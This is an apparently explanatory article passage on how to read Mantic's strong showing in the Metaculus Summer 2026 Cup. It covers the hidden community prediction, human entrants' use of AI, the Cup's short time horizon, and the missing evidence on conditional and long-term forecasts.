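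Metaculus initially hides the community prediction, which limits how much a system can rely on it. Human entrants can also consult it once it appears, so it gives an advantage only to those who use it better than their rivals. FutureEval also partly addresses this concern, because its spring bots nearly matched the Pros without seeing their forecasts. For Mantic, the best evidence would be its Cup score from the periods when the community prediction was hidden. Without that, it is unclear how much its system relied on the crowd. The cases on Mantic's home page show that the system does more than copy, but Mantic selected them.

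De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The Summer 2026 Cup therefore pitted automatic systems against people who could use similar systems as assistants. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because Mantic finished ahead of people who had access to AI as well as their own judgment, but nobody knows how many of them used it or how well. Access to AI also makes the Cup a poor test of unaided human forecasting. ForecastBench's 2024 superforecasters may be a better standard for that, since the AI available to them was much weaker.

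The advantage of having a person involved may also be shrinking. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Answering it from the Cup's results would require knowing which entrants worked alone, which used AI for research, and which mostly approved a model's forecasts.

The Cup covers only the near future. Its questions resolve within a season of about four months, so they cannot show how well anyone forecasts events a year or more away. Mantic already sells forecasts beyond the Cup's range, up to a year ahead. Many of the Cup's questions are short ones about things that probably won't happen this month. Mantic's score on these may be weak evidence of how well it forecasts slower changes, where it is less safe to assume that things will stay as they are.

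Alexander accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but thinks researchers still need to find out how quickly that success fades on other kinds. Alexander's November article gives the example of a conditional forecast about how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Mantic's 100,000 company forecasts are also conditional. A high place in the Cup offers no direct evidence about them, because every Cup question is about what will happen, while a conditional forecast has to separate the effect of an event from everything that tends to accompany it.

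Alexander notes that superforecasters, too, earned their reputation on elections, wars and other near-term events with clear outcomes, and that there is much less evidence about how well they forecast long-term or very unusual events. A client who wants a ten-year forecast cannot choose between Mantic and a human team by comparing their ten-year records, because Mantic has existed only since 2024 and few people have made enough ten-year forecasts to be judged on them.
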